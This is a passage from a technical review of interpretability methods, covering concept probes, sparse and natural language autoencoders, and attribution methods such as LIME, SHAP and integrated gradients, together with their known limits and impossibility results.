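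The networks in these experiments had already trained on large general collections, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those in Shah and colleagues' experiment. The top half, the shortcut, showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed other digits, clothing or vehicles. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks got every mismatched test picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half well if it showed digits or clothing, but it did much less well with cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. When the top half matched the label only 99% or 95% of the time, the new layer did nearly as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone, even for vehicles.

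A network can fail completely on the minority group and still compute the core feature, but whether it does depends on the data. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that no theory yet justifies assuming that a network will compute the core feature, and in their XOR theorem a strong enough shortcut suppresses it. Information can also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved accuracy on the worst groups by training the new classifier on features from all layers.

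Retraining the last layer also did less to change a preference for texture over shape. On pictures where the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without their original texture. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%.

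### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, tries to get from presence to use. The auditor supplies examples with and without a concept, such as striped and unstriped objects, and chooses a layer and an output class. A linear probe separates the two sets of activations, and the direction in which it does so, v, is the concept activation vector. TCAV then calculates how the class score f would change if the activations h moved slightly in that direction:

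S = ∇f(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples for which S is positive. A score near 1 means moving in the concept's direction almost always raises the class score, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

A high score shows that the network is sensitive to the direction v, which may not represent only the concept. In the layer with one neuron for the bird and one for the background, if the output uses only the bird neuron, the gradient is (1, 0). If water birds and water usually occur together and the background neuron is noisy, a probe for water will use both neurons and might find the direction (0.6, 0.8). S is then 0.6 for every picture, so the TCAV score for water is 1, the highest possible, even though the output doesn't depend on the background neuron. The score depends only on the sign of S, so it would also be 1 if S were 0.001 for every picture.

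A probe can also include a suppressor variable, and v then points partly towards whatever cancels the noise. A later version of the method replaces the trained probe with the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Both versions failed Rane and colleagues' tests. In one test, the researchers took a network that had never seen timestamps in training, pasted timestamps into the pictures used to audit it, and made them increasingly common in pictures that also showed a lens. The original method gave the timestamp from 0.5% to 11% of total importance on very similar sets of pictures, and the later version gave it about 9%.

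TCAV also requires somebody to name the concept first, which limits its use against unsuspected shortcuts, the subject of a user study described later.

### Scores for individual neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for neurons that respond to a known shortcut. Their method needs pictures in which someone has outlined the shortcut. For each neuron, it produces a heatmap of the regions that influence the neuron, keeps the strongest part, and calculates the fraction of that part inside the outline. If 150 of the strongest part's 200 pixels are on the shortcut, the score for that picture is 0.75. The neuron's score is the average over 50 pictures.

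The researchers applied this to ISIC, a public collection of photographs of skin lesions. In their training set, 47% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 had scores from 0.0 to 0.8. High-scoring neurons consistently responded to the patch and low-scoring ones to the lesion. Many in between responded to the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others.

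To test whether the high-scoring neurons mattered, Le and colleagues cut the connections from every neuron with a score above 0.7. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch pasted in rose only from 37% to 40%, when it should have risen sharply if these neurons had been responsible for the reliance on the patch. Deep feature reweighting raised accuracy to 71% but barely changed the average neuron score, which went from 0.40 to 0.39. The scores therefore identified neurons that respond to the patch, but not the combination of neurons that produced the decisions.

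Scores were also a poor guide to differences between networks. A vision transformer, an image model that compares all regions of a picture with one another, had an average score of 0.23, lower than the ResNet's, but did worse on malignant lesions with a patch, getting only 16% right. Its information about the patch may have been more spread out. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports a similar contrast on pictures with misleading backgrounds. Keeping only the 50 neurons that responded least to the background improved a ResNet-50's accuracy in the worst group, but the same kind of selection made results worse for DINOv2, a vision transformer.

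Removing connections throughout the ResNet worked better than removing neurons from one layer. Le and colleagues found a set of connections whose removal made accuracy nearly the same with and without a patch. But removing them also lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, from 57% to about 49%, so some of those connections had helped the network recognise malignancy.

### ICON decomposition

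Rane and colleagues developed ICON to deal with the correlations that mislead probes and TCAV. The auditor supplies a layer's activations for a few hundred held-out examples, along with each example's correct answer and its labels for all the concepts under suspicion. ICON divides the variance of the activations into a share for each concept, a share for the correct answer, and an unexplained remainder. The shares add up to 1. The calculation has four steps:

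1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of neurons that vary together most strongly.
2. Subtract what this pair accounts for and repeat, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total association.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Give the top concept all the variance it can explain, and give each later one only what it adds.
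4. Add up each concept's variance over all the pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

Suppose a layer has one neuron, which records a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex. Income alone explains 25% of the neuron's variance, so a probe for income would partly succeed. ICON ranks sex first and attributes all the variance to it, leaving none for income. If the auditor had left sex off the list of concepts, ICON would attribute 25% to income and leave 75% unexplained. The unexplained share is a useful warning that the list is incomplete, although it can also mean that the network represents a listed concept nonlinearly.

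In the skin-lesion tests, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variance explained by the listed variables to either the lens or the timestamp in the last two layers when the network had not trained on them. Rane and colleagues also trained nine networks on data with a lens in 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. As the networks relied more on the lens, the share ICON attributed to it in the final output rose to 43%.

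Information about the lens was present in the early layers of all these networks, because the lens was visible in the pictures. This information had nearly disappeared a few layers before the output in the network that had never trained on the lens, but it remained to the end in a network that used the lens as a shortcut. So the share in an early layer shows only that information is present, while the share in the final output is much better evidence that the network uses it.

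ICON was also the most accurate of eight methods on the internal layers of networks trained on artificial images, where the true share of each concept was known. On a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement), its error just before the output was 0.22, and the next best was 0.39. But the true shares measured how much each concept changed the layer, not the decision, and they included 13 concepts that altered the image but were irrelevant to the answer. The results therefore show that ICON describes a layer's contents well, which is not quite the same as finding what drives the output.

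Rane and colleagues tested ICON on real data, using a network that predicted from brain scans whether middle-aged and older people were binge drinkers. The network was 60.0% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a probe also linked it to body mass index and other health measures. To check this, they trained a new network on a subset of the data in which sex did not predict drinking, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports ICON's result, though the smaller training set may account for some of it.

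ICON remains an observational method. If two concepts are almost identical in the audit data, it assigns their shared variance to the one with the larger weight. This rule is a convention and could be wrong. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's results with targeted tests.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far can test only features that someone has listed. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the activations themselves. It approximates each activation vector as a sum,

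h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where the directions d are the same for every input and most of the amounts a are zero for any one input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number or size of the amounts. If superposition is roughly right, the directions may correspond to single features even where the neurons do not.

The output is a list of unnamed directions. A person or another model names each one from the inputs where it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training does not reward directions for being understandable, and that a name can fit well because it describes something only correlated with what the direction responds to. For example, a direction called "water" might respond to large blue areas.

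To test whether a network uses a direction, a researcher can remove it. This is called ablation. The researcher runs the network up to the chosen layer, subtracts aₖdₖ from the activations, and lets the remaining layers finish. The change in output,

f(h) − f(h − aₖdₖ),

measures the network's reliance on that direction for that input. A large change is causal evidence that the direction matters, whatever its name. It is weaker evidence about the named feature, because the name could be wrong and because subtraction can produce activations that no real input would cause.

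If removing a direction doesn't change the output, the network may still use the feature. Suppose two directions both carry information about the background, and the output depends on the larger of the two amounts. When both amounts are 1, removing either direction alone has no effect, but removing both does. The autoencoder may also have missed the direction the network uses, because its coverage has gaps that are hard to predict.

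### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show how such features affect one another as the model produces a single output. Researchers first train a replacement model that imitates the original but has components they can examine. For one prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a graph.

Šekrst and Geld describe an example from 2025, in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph of the model's computation showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California in the original model, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing the Texas feature should not have produced California's capital if the feature had merely accompanied the answer.

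Without the intervention, the graph would have been only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answers through different computations. Each graph also applies to a single prompt and takes considerable work to interpret. A graph for one loan application might show that the formality of the letter affected the decision, but not how often this happens across thousands of applications.

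### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate:

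fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8. This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, then penalised the verbaliser for moving far from that style.

The descriptions can suggest causes that nobody had considered. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken slight cues in the prompt as signs that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one such prompt, the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions eventually led them to the cause, which was faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

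Descriptions also contain false details, and accurate reconstruction does not show that an explanation is right. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description needs only to identify an activation, not explain what it does. They imagine a description that mentions words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

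*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this argument. An autoencoder that began by producing implausible claims ended up with a reconstruction score (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.68, almost as high as the standard version's 0.70. But another language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard version's. The reconstruction score therefore does little to favour plausible claims, though plausible claims are not necessarily true.

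Editing a description gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit theme with a mouse theme, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This changed the end of the next line as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show that the activation affects the output, but they doubt that the edits establish anything more specific, such as that the activation is a belief or a plan.

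An auditor needs to know whether these descriptions help predict what would change a model's answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviour found in language models. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so. The researchers measured the effects of many such edits and turned them into claims that a given edit would matter. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the outcomes no better than agents that had only the transcript.

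*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a narrower test with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. The researchers showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. When the model chose that wrong option, they removed the square and asked again. The square had influenced the model if it now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. Another model then read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had influenced the answer, using labelled examples as a guide. The test included 438 cases with influence and 438 without.

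The researchers also improved the autoencoder by having it read activations from many layers and earlier parts of the text, and by training it further, which reduced its false claims. The new version did better on most of their tests, but not at recognising the influence of the hint. Training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds did not help with this either.

The same kind of autoencoder was good at revealing information that the model held but could not easily output. Qwen3-8B usually predicted when a book was written, or a writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying what an activation contains and explaining what it does.

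Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would do with a different input. Their test also used the activation at the square, before the model had settled on an answer, so the description could not include anything the model computed later. They had to remove the hint and run the model again to find out which answers depended on it.

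## How attribution methods score the inputs behind one decision

An attribution method takes a trained model and a single input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and gives each feature of that input a score for its part in the output. Four widely used methods are LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that produced the heatmaps of the copyright tag. Each method calculates something different, even though their scores look alike, and a feature's score can differ from how much the model relies on it.

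### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME imitates the model near one input with a linear model that is small enough to read. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels. (For a text, the parts are words.)
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
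3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Select a small number of patches, often ten, and fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs.

The fit minimises the weighted error

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches remain. The coefficients of g are the scores.

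Suppose a picture has only two patches, an animal and some snow, and a model's output for "wolf" is 0.9 with both patches, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.2 with only the animal and 0.1 with neither. The linear model 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal fits all four outputs exactly, so LIME gives the snow a score of 0.7 and the animal 0.1. A linear model rarely fits a real model's outputs this well. When the fit is inexact, LIME's scores depend on how the user divided the picture into patches and on σ, which controls how much less weight altered pictures get as they differ more from the original.

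LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it without access to the parameters. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and about ten minutes for Inception, a large image network of the time. How the input is divided into parts limits what LIME can find. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

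In LIME's best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, and the errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it.

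At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked again without explanations, so some of the change may come from answering the questions twice. The experiment also didn't measure how often image networks confuse huskies with wolves, although Samek and Müller cite it as a finding about current deep networks.

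### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which scores features with a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. The calculation starts from the model's average output, with no features known. It then reveals the input's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The change can depend on which features are already known, so the calculation repeats this for every possible order and averages the results:

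φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the score of feature i, M is the number of features, S ranges over every subset of the other features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The Shapley scores for a decision add up to the difference between the model's output for that decision and its average output. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature gets no credit, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much whichever other features are present. They proved that Shapley's formula is the only additive scoring rule that meets all three requirements. LIME with its usual settings fails at least one of them.

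An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. That means 1,024 sets for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples some of the sets and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but with the weights

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where s is the size of a set and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the fit over all sets gives the Shapley values exactly. For certain kinds of model there are faster methods.

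### What it means for a feature to be missing

Shapley values treat a model's features as players in a game, which requires calculating v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the auditor has to choose a way to fill in the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for Shapley values applies only after that choice is made.

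Independent filling draws values for the unknown features from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, while conditional filling draws them only from cases that match the known features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that ignores one of its two inputs. In a slightly changed version of their example, the model outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and equal 1 in the case being explained.

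| Known features | Expected output, independent filling | Expected output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. Independent filling then replaces x₁ with its average, 0. Conditional filling sets x₁ equal to x₂, because the two must be equal, so the expected output is 1.

With independent filling, revealing x₁ raises the expected output by 1 in either order and revealing x₂ never changes it, so x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0. With conditional filling, whichever feature is revealed first raises the expected output by 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

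Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Suppose x₁ is income from payslips and x₂ is the same income from bank statements. An auditor who asks what would happen if the bank-statement column were corrupted needs credits of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because this model's output would not change. Someone who asks how much a bank statement helps to predict the model's decision needs credits of 0.5 for each. The auditor has to choose which question to ask, because that choice can't be calculated.

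Janzing and colleagues favour independent filling. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the outside world, and that scoring an input means considering what would happen if it alone changed. This matches the definition of reliance as a change in output when one feature changes. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling and used independent filling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right method, and believe that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional definition made it worse.

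Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of filling method should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. Predicted risk fell much further when the scores came from independent filling.

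This test was bound to favour independent filling. Their model was linear in the log odds of default, and for a linear model independent filling gives each feature the score

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − mean of feature i),

where wᵢ is its coefficient. That is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average. The formula also means that an applicant with an average income gets a score of zero for income, even if the model relies heavily on it.

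In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug so that they depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 because it gives some credit to correlated genes that the model left out. This helps a biologist decide which genes to test next, but the extra genes it recovers have no effect on the model.

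The same sharing of credit could help an auditor look for proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional filling gave it credit because it correlates with the features the model used. A forbidden attribute could get credit in the same way. That credit would show that the model's output varies with the attribute, but not that the lender used it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler check of correlations can also find proxies.

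Each way of filling in features has its own source of error. Independent filling, such as shuffling a column, can create records that could not exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional filling requires another model of how the features are related. Mistakes in that model affect the scores. Independent filling can also give credit to a suppressor variable, and that credit is correct if the question is what the model relies on.

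*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of these methods, still describes the choice as unsettled. It contrasts Janzing and colleagues with risk management researchers, who prefer conditional filling because it avoids testing the model on implausible cases.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its inputs measures how the output would respond to a very small change in each feature. It can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

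Their method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path:

1. Choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image.
2. Create a series of inputs along the straight line from the baseline to the real input x.
3. Calculate the gradient at each one.
4. Average the gradients for each feature and multiply by the difference between its real value and its baseline value.

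As a formula, the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The method needs access to gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were enough.

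Attribution scores depend on the baseline. Suppose a model sets a loan limit equal to the smaller of two amounts: x₁, which the applicant's income can support, and x₂, which the property can support. For one applicant, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, so the limit is 1.

| Baseline (x₁, x₂) | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the baseline is an applicant with neither income nor property, income sets the limit along the whole path and gets all the credit, but if the baseline applicant has the same income and no property, the property gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, but both baselines meet that condition.

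A poor baseline can also hide a shortcut in an image. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black ink beside a skin lesion would score zero even if the classifier relied only on the ink. With a white baseline, the ink could get a nonzero score, but white pixels would score zero.

No baseline suits every purpose, and *IG2* (2024) reports that researchers have not agreed on which is best. However, a method needs a baseline if its scores are to add up to the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a function that always outputs the same number c. No feature affects the output, so every score must be zero, and the scores add up to c only if c is zero.

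The path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with the same role and the same values. More recent methods, including the one in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), nevertheless bend the path to suit the model.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a network, dividing the output among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. In their basic rule, neuron k passes its relevance Rₖ down to each neuron i that feeds it, in proportion to what i contributed:

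R(i ← k) = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the layer above.

For example, suppose a network's score for "horse" is 6, with neuron A contributing 8 and neuron B contributing −2. These contributions are the neurons' relevance scores. If the copyright tag supplied three quarters of A's input and the horse one quarter, the tag receives 6 of A's 8 and the horse receives 2. If B responds only to the horse, the horse also receives B's −2. The final scores are 6 for the tag and 0 for the horse.

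Layer-wise relevance propagation takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it needs much less computation than LIME. It requires full access to the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues define the method by a set of constraints that many rules satisfy, so users have to choose among them. The basic rule breaks down when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. A common remedy adds a small constant to the denominator, and researchers often use different rules for different layers.

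Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Consider these two networks:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input. When x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, both output 1, but the basic rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. No experiment on the inputs could distinguish the networks, so at least one pair of scores must be a poor measure of reliance.

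The main practical differences between the four methods are:

| Method | Access needed | What the scores add up to | Main choices | Cost for one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | No fixed total | Parts of the input, σ | Thousands of model runs |
| SHAP | Outputs and sample data | Output minus average output | How to fill in missing features | Up to 2^M sets of features, usually sampled |
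| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Output minus baseline output | Baseline, path | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Whole network | Output | Rule for each layer | One forward and one backward pass |

### Disagreement between methods

The methods can disagree even when each is calculated exactly. For the loan limit above, with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to income, while Shapley values split it equally between income and the property. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example's function, concede that choosing between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

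Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees counted it as disagreement when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when the scores were only on different scales.

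The researchers used these complaints to define measures of disagreement, such as feature agreement, which is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. They compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across several types of model. In a separate survey, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

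A credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), shows that agreement between attribution methods can depend on how it is measured. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten highest-ranked features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings summarise many loan applications, so the two methods may agree more or less closely on any one of them.

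Some disagreement between attribution methods is only sampling noise. LIME and Kernel SHAP both use random samples, so their scores change when an auditor runs them again on the same input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore measures how much each method's scores vary across repeated runs before comparing the methods. A difference between LIME and SHAP means little if two runs of LIME differ by at least as much.

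Explanations also vary between models that make the same decision, as they did among Apicella and colleagues' networks. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP scores for pairs of models that gave the same prediction, across 20 datasets. The models' three highest-scored features differed in 76.8% of the pairs, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because the version of SHAP checked in the study gives identical scores every time.

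People can also deliberately mislead attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for complete and linear methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, a score of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores a feature, nor does a positive score guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output. Auditors often make both inferences.

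A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The baseline can be a single input, as in integrated gradients, or a whole dataset, as in SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, it gives feature j the same score it would give if fⱼ were the whole model.

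Now suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to small changes in one feature of a particular input. The auditor sees only the feature's score and uses any rule to turn it into a verdict. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of recognising a model that responds, and specificity its chance of recognising one that does not, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

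specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to telling whether an increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. There are three main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of small changes that the auditor is asking about.
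- The possible models include ones with the behaviour in question near the input and simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input is 5, the baseline is 0, and the auditor wants to know how the output changes as the input varies between 4 and 6. Completeness fixes the score at f(5) − f(0), whatever values f takes between 0 and 5.

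| Model's output between 4 and 6 | f(5) | f(0) | Score | Effect of raising the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| x − 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| 6 − x | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |

All three models get a score of 1. If f(0) were 1 instead, all three would get a score of 0, even though nothing had changed near the input. The same argument works for models with more features that depend on only one of them. Under completeness and linearity, every other feature gets a score of zero, so that one feature gets the whole difference in output. Adjusting the output far from the input can therefore give the feature any score without changing the behaviour the auditor is asking about.

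These scores can still answer some questions despite the theorem. If the baseline is the same photograph with the copyright tag erased, integrated gradients gives zero to every pixel outside the tag, and the scores of the tag's pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is the model's reliance on the tag. But an auditor who has both photographs can get this number without an attribution method, by running the model on each.

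Since the theorem concerns the worst case, networks trained on real data could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the effect on the output, and checked whether the scores had predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients affected its results, but neither of the two baselines was reliable.

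Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they describe the model's behaviour close to the input. On images, every method performed close to guessing. The image results matter less for auditors, who seldom ask about single pixels. The researchers also had to approximate SHAP on images by blocking out groups of pixels.

### Fixing the question and querying the model

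Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. To test whether a classifier responds to a watermark, for instance, an auditor first decides how large a change in the watermark to consider and how large a change in the output would matter. The auditor then tries many random changes of that size to the watermark and checks whether the output changes enough to matter.

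This works if the output cannot jump too suddenly. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the feature, δ the largest change in the feature under consideration, and ε the smallest effect on the output that matters. For one feature and n runs of the model, their result is

specificity = 1, sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The specificity is perfect because changing the feature never changes the output of a model that doesn't use it. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 92% after five runs.

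The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a small image classifier but demands a lot of compute for a large model, and a real watermark has far more than ten pixels. An auditor can avoid most of these runs by testing one meaningful change, such as erasing the whole watermark.

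### Later results

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. No ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up to a total. A computer proof checker has verified the proof.

One accurate model relies more on the income column from payslips, and another relies more on the one from bank statements. A faithful ranking puts payslips first for one model and bank statements first for the other, so it changes if retraining produces the other model. A ranking can be the same for both models only if it is wrong about one of them or leaves the two columns unordered. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to use a ranking to learn about the data. An auditor of one particular model does not need the ranking to stay the same after retraining, because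 it should change when the model does.

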